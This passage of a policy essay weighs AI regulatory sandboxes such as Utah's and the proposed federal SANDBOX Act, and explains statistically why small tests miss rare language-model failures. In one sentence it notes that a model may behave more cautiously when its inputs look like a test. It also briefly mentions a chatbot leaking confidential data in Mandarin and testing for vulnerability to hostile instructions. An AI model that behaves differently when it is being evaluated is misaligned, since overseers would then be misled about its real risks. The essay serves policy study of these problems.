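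The public would also see less of the federal scheme than of Utah's. Utah publishes its signed agreements, including the drug lists and the figures that companies must report, and the Utah Legislature (2024) requires a yearly report on findings, which is public. Utah does keep applications confidential, although the Doctronic contract has the company's proposal attached.

The SANDBOX Act would require a company to tell consumers on a website that it was in the programme and, where applicable, that the product was experimental. In Utah, Doctronic's patients must acknowledge its disclosures before using the service. Congress would receive all the application materials, but the bill does not require OSTP to publish the agreements or the incident reports. The list of rules to amend or repeal would, however, appear in the Congressional Record every year.

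## What a small supervised test can show about AI safety

Utah expects to learn about AI by excusing a few companies from its rules and observing them. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, doubts that regulators learn much this way. Her paper *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025) argues that ten years of fintech sandboxes provide little support for AI sandboxes. She accepts that the firms benefit, since economists at the Bank for International Settlements found evidence that the UK's sandbox helped young firms raise capital. But that research does not cover whether regulators wrote better rules or customers were better off.

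### Allen's objections

She first argues that sandboxes test a skewed sample of firms. Joining is voluntary, so regulators learn nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that say the law does not apply to them. The regulator then chooses among the applicants, often without clear criteria, which skews the sample further.

Firms that deny the law applies to them may matter most. Many Canadian crypto platforms claimed they did not have to register, and a regulator that watched only its sandbox would have missed them. Allen's point about compliant firms is too broad for AI, though, because the companies in Spain's pilot and the UK's AI Airlock mostly came to find out how to comply. Those programmes had a different bias, since the Airlock admitted only firms that already had test data and somewhere to run the tests.

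Allen's next objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts an industry's interests ahead of the public's. This can happen without corruption. A regulator that gets most of its information from one company may come to see the product as the company does, especially if it has no technical experts to challenge the company's claims. Allen thinks a sandbox makes this more likely because the regulator has chosen the firm and shares some responsibility for its success. By the end of the test, the firm may also have employees and customers, which makes it harder to withdraw the relief.

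Canada's crypto platforms fit this description, but other cases do not. Brazil's central bank rejected most applicants, Kenya's regulator discontinued seven tests, and the American consumer agency would not rush its review of Upstart's new variables. Allen identifies a plausible pressure on regulators but does not measure how often they give in to it.

She also expects knowledge to stay inside one agency. A regulator that wants "its" firm to succeed may be reluctant to share what it learns, and she notes that before the 2008 crisis, financial agencies failed to discuss risks that cut across their fields. Utah's Medical Licensing Board described a gap of this kind, whatever its cause, when it said it had learned about the prescription-renewal agreement only after the service opened.

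Finally, Allen thinks the guidance firms get in a sandbox may help them more than the waivers do, because sandboxes seem to work best when regulators give firms a lot of attention. She also infers that regulators do much of their learning in these conversations with firms. An innovation hub can provide the same conversations without waiving any rules, so she concludes that "loosening regulations is not a prerequisite for regulatory learning".

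### The case for AI sandboxes

Allen was responding to a case for AI sandboxes that Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, made in a 2023 post on the Oxford Law Blogs. Ringe argued that legislation is too slow for AI. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers were still negotiating it two years later. A regulator can change the terms of a sandbox much faster than a parliament can amend a law. Ringe also expected sandboxes to bring products to market sooner, reveal risks before a full launch, and let regulators and companies work out rules together.

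He admitted that a sandbox could have inadequate safeguards, too narrow a scope or inconsistent terms, and that a good one would be expensive. His argument about speed is strong, at least where a regulator can act on the results without new legislation. His argument about safety is less developed, because he does not discuss how many people a test would need or how long it would have to last.

The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more cautious but still favourable. It describes a project in the fifth cohort of the UK's fintech sandbox that led to rule amendments letting financial firms accept portable electronic identities. More often, regulators issued guidance on existing law. This supports Allen's view of advice, although some of that guidance might not have existed without the tests.

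The OECD shares several of her worries. Regulators often use desk research to judge whether a product is innovative, with no common standard. Officials without AI expertise may reject a sound project because they do not understand it, or draw the wrong conclusions from a test. The study recommends training and cooperation between agencies. It also describes a rule in Taiwan that could limit learning. Once the financial regulator has approved an application, it rejects later ones with a similar business model because they are no longer innovative, so it never sees whether a second firm gets the same result.

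The problem of knowledge staying in one agency has the most practical solution. In *Regulatory Cooperation in AI Sandboxes*, Plato-Shinar and Godwin recommend a detailed written agreement between regulators, modelled on the one for the UK's Digital Securities Sandbox, which the FCA and the Bank of England run together. Each keeps its own powers, but they have agreed to share information early, consult each other on policy and give notice of important investigations into participants. A similar agreement in Utah could have brought in the Medical Board before the first patient.

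Capture is harder to prevent. *Learning from Practice* (2025), from the data-policy think tank CIPL, recommends publishing a report on each test, as Norway's data protection authority does, which would let outsiders question a regulator's judgement. But CIPL also wants regulators to act as "collaborative partners" and to offer forbearance where appropriate, which would create the closeness that worries Allen. CIPL and Allen largely agree on advice. CIPL says regulators should save sandboxes for questions that need a live experiment, because sandboxes are expensive and lighter tools can often achieve similar results. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, answers innovators' questions within 15 working days.

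### Allen's separate doubts about generative AI

Allen also doubted that generative AI was useful enough to justify relaxing any rules. Writing in early 2025, she pointed to a model that miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and to legal research tools that made frequent errors. One of these tools hallucinated in more than a third of its answers. She did not expect more data and computing power to fix such errors, and she saw few uses that businesses would pay for.

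Later progress has made these doubts outdated. AI models are far more capable than when she wrote, and businesses use them widely. Even retrieving documents before answering, a technique that had disappointed her in legal research, produced no hallucinations in the Airlock's test of a medical tool.

Her objections to sandboxes do not depend on her view of the technology. The maker of an excellent product can win over a regulator at least as easily as the maker of a poor one. Better models also make failures harder to detect in a safety test, because rarer failures take more uses to observe.

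### What a clean record proves

Doctors faced this problem before AI regulators did. In the 1990s, surgeons who had adopted new keyhole techniques were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if no harm occurs in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the harm rate is about 3/n.

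The formula follows from a short calculation. Suppose each use of a product causes harm with probability p. The chance that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true harm rate were higher than 3/n, the test would show no harm less than one time in 20.

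The table applies the formula to tests of different sizes, assuming that each person uses the product once and nobody comes to harm.

| Clean uses | Upper limit on harm rate | People harmed per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 250 (Doctronic's threshold for each group of drugs) | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 500 (the trader lender's borrowers) | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
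| 20,000 (the cap in Malaysia's Green Lane) | 0.015% | 150 |

These limits are the highest rates of harm that are still plausible after the test. They are not estimates of the actual rate, and a product with a clean record may be perfectly safe. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A regulator might allow 300 mild rashes per million uses of a skin cream but not 300 strokes per million prescription renewals.

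A small test works much better for common problems. If 10 percent of the trader lender's 500 borrowers default, the regulator can be fairly confident that the true rate is between about 7 and 13 percent. That may be enough to decide whether phone records work as well as payslips. A single failure can also reveal a fault, though even thousands of uses without a failure only put an upper limit on how common the fault can be.

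A sandbox test can miss a language model's rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports eight failures in 100,000 runs of one model. At that rate, a test of 500 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of catching even one failure, and a test of 10,000 runs would have only about a 55 percent chance.

The same failure would matter a great deal after launch. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. A popular chatbot could quickly reach a million uses, which would produce about 80 failures at a rate of eight in 100,000.

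### When the calculation fails

The formula makes assumptions that an AI test can easily violate. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, each case must have only two possible outcomes, the cases must be independent, and the probability must stay constant.

Even a pass-or-fail test needs a definition of failure. The stress-testing study gave models the same 90 prompts and counted failures in three ways: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish about 6 percent of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse about 14 percent of the time. A regulator could therefore change the results, and perhaps which model looked safer, by changing the definition. It should define failure before the test, when nobody knows which definition will favour the company.

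Test cases are often less independent than they look. Suppose 100 patients each use a medical chatbot 100 times, and none of the 10,000 conversations causes harm. If the danger comes from a medical condition that the chatbot overlooks, a patient's hundredth conversation adds little evidence to the first. The upper limit on the rate of harm is then closer to 3 percent, based on 100 patients, than to 0.03 percent, based on 10,000 conversations. In the stress-testing study, each model similarly gave 9,000 answers to only 90 different prompts. Repeating prompts is a good way to measure how often a model fails on the same question, but it leaves most questions untested.

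Test users may also differ from later users. Volunteers may be more careful or better informed than average, and the company may have chosen a hospital or school that can support them well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies this difference as one reason small trials miss failures, and the much larger number of uses after launch as another. In a pilot in Singapore, a chatbot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote in Mandarin, a problem that thousands more questions in English might never have exposed.

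Some harms are slow or hidden, so a test can miss them. If a test detects only one in ten of the harms it causes, the upper limit on the harm rate becomes ten times higher. After 10,000 uses with no detected harm, the limit would be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 people in a million. A regulator can partly correct for this by following up a random sample of users, but only for harms that appear before the follow-up ends. Harm from a loan might take a year or more to appear.

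If a developer replaces its model halfway through a test of 10,000 uses, only the last 5,000 are direct evidence about the version it will sell, and the limit doubles to 0.06 percent. Upstart wanted to add many variables at once, which shows how soon test results can go out of date. A model may also behave more cautiously when its inputs look like a test than it would in ordinary use.

These problems can occur together, and a larger test does not solve most of them. A test with a million uses could still give a falsely reassuring result if it had the wrong users, an old version of the system and no follow-up.

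### Harm outside the test

Fintech regulators could cap the money at risk, a safeguard that is often missing for AI. The trader lender, for example, could lend no more than $100,000 in total during its test. In a payment test, the regulator can limit each transfer and require the company to refund any missing money. The regulator then knows the most that customers can lose directly, even without knowing how often the product fails. Indirect harm, such as a family falling behind on rent after a bad loan, is harder to cap.

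Narrow AI products can have similar limits. Utah can restrict which drugs an AI may renew and how many patients it may serve, so most of the danger falls on people who agreed to take part. But general-purpose AI can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so one test user could ask it to write thousands of fraudulent messages or find weaknesses in somebody else's computer system. The victims would be people outside the test who had not agreed to the risk, and the company might not know who they were. A cap of 500 users would not limit the number of victims.

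Money laundering poses a similar problem in finance because it also hurts people who are not customers. The central banks of India and Brazil refused to relax their rules against it, even for a small test. AI regulators could likewise relax rules that protect consenting users but keep those that protect everyone else.

AI products are also more likely than most payment services to share a fault, because many companies build on the same few models. A fault in one model can affect a tutoring app, a hiring tool and a medical note-taker at once. Regulators who test only the tutoring app in a sandbox may find the fault without realising that it affects the other products. They can learn about the shared model from such a test only if they record which model the app uses and tell other regulators what went wrong.

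### Why a developer would take part

Ringe thought companies would find a sandbox truly attractive only if it had an "experimentation clause" that let the regulator apply existing law flexibly. He dismissed the sandbox in the draft AI Act as closer to a "symbolic marketing trick" because it lacked such a clause. The final Act gives authorities some discretion in applying the rules within the limits of the law, but no general power to waive them. His prediction has held up only partly, since Spain's pilot and the Airlock drew plenty of applicants without offering exemptions.

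Those applicants would soon have to meet demanding rules, but a developer bound by few rules has no use for an exemption and little need for advice on compliance. It can test its product on the public without permission. Entering a sandbox would take staff time and might reveal information it would rather keep private. CIPL lists fear of enforcement, leaks of confidential information, bad publicity and the loss of a head start among the reasons firms hesitate to enter.

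Which companies apply to a sandbox affects what regulators can learn from it. Sandboxes attract companies in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and finance, where regulators can already demand information. They are less likely to attract the developer of a general chatbot that falls outside those rules, even if its product poses less familiar risks. Offering broad relief can draw in such developers only if the government has rules they want to avoid, and the companies that apply will tend to be those that gain most from avoiding them.

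Liability poses a similar dilemma. The OECD warned that firms might not want to expose their algorithms and trade secrets to a regulator without some legal protection. But if a government removes liability for harm, people harmed by the test lose compensation and the company has less reason to be careful.

Governments can offer other incentives. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which draws on a November 2025 discussion among officials and experts from seven countries, reports that Israel gives grants to participating firms and money, legal advice and mentoring to regulators. Singapore offers access to specialist testers. These incentives cost public money but leave the rules in place. They also let a government choose companies based on what it can learn from them, including small firms that could not otherwise afford to take part.

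Strict safety requirements could discourage small firms from entering sandboxes in South Korea, according to the OECD. This is one reason to match safeguards to the risk, though a new product's risk is hard to know before testing. A regulator can start with a few closely supervised users and loosen the terms as evidence comes in, as Utah does.

### Testing before release

Many questions about AI safety do not require a live test with relaxed rules. The pilot in Singapore that exposed the Mandarin leak matched 17 AI-using organisations from nine countries with 16 specialist testing firms from the United States, the UK and Europe. The products included chatbots, tools that summarise documents, and systems for healthcare, finance and human resources. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Its testers look for invented facts, unwanted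 content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile instructions.

Outside testing answers one of Allen's objections better than an ordinary sandbox does. A specialist examines the product, so the regulator does not have to rely on the company's account or become an expert on every product. Buscemi and colleagues suggest research centres, standards organisations and private firms for this role in Europe. But the testers need to be independent. A testing firm that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should approve the tests in advance and publish at least a summary of the results.

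Testing before release can also cover far more cases than a sandbox can. A developer can run a model 100,000 times to look for one rare fault, whereas no regulator would recruit 100,000 patients for that purpose. Researchers are trying to make so many runs unnecessary. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* predicts risks at the scale of a full launch from far fewer queries. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* extrapolates from batches of about 500 to 1,000 runs, although its estimates become less certain the further they go beyond the data.

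*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such forecasts can hide a real fault if they are too low, or cause a false alarm and send testers to the wrong place if they are too high. It proposes a scoring method that can penalise the two errors differently. How a regulator weighs them is a policy choice as well as a statistical one, because missing a fault in a prescribing system is usually worse than delaying the system by a month, but the reverse might be true of a system that suggests recipes.

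The main weakness of testing before release is that it measures only what the AI produces, while what happens to people also depends on how they respond. A test that counts how often a chatbot recommends the wrong dose cannot show how many patients would take that dose, how many would call a pharmacist first, or how many would trust the next answer more because the last ten were right.

### Reporting after release

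Companies that report incidents tell a regulator about serious failures and harm once a product has real users. A duty to report can apply to every company in a market, including those that would never enter a sandbox, so it avoids the self-selection that Allen criticises. Mexico's figures on crowdfunding defaults came from reporting by licensed platforms, and Malaysia collects monthly performance records from institutions that use AI to check identities.

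Rare harms are much easier to detect when a product has more users. Suppose a product seriously harms 0.03 percent of its users, and people recognise and report only one case in ten. A million users would produce about 300 cases and 30 reports, enough for a regulator to notice a pattern. A sandbox test with 10,000 users would produce about three cases and probably no reports.

But those 300 people have already been hurt. Regulators also need to know how many people use each product, because a safe product with many users can generate more incident reports than a dangerous one with few. Companies may under-report if every report leads to a penalty, as the Reserve Bank of India's AI committee recognised. No company can report a harm that neither it nor the victim notices, such as a wrongly refused loan. To find those cases, a regulator needs access to the decisions and the power to check a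 random sample of them.

These methods would leave less for the trader lender's live test to establish. Independent testers could first use invented applicants to check whether men and women with similar phone records get similar scores. The live test, for which the regulator would relax the proof-of-income rule, would then only need to show who repays. After a wider launch, regular reports on defaults and checks on refused applications could pick up problems too rare to show up among 500 borrowers.
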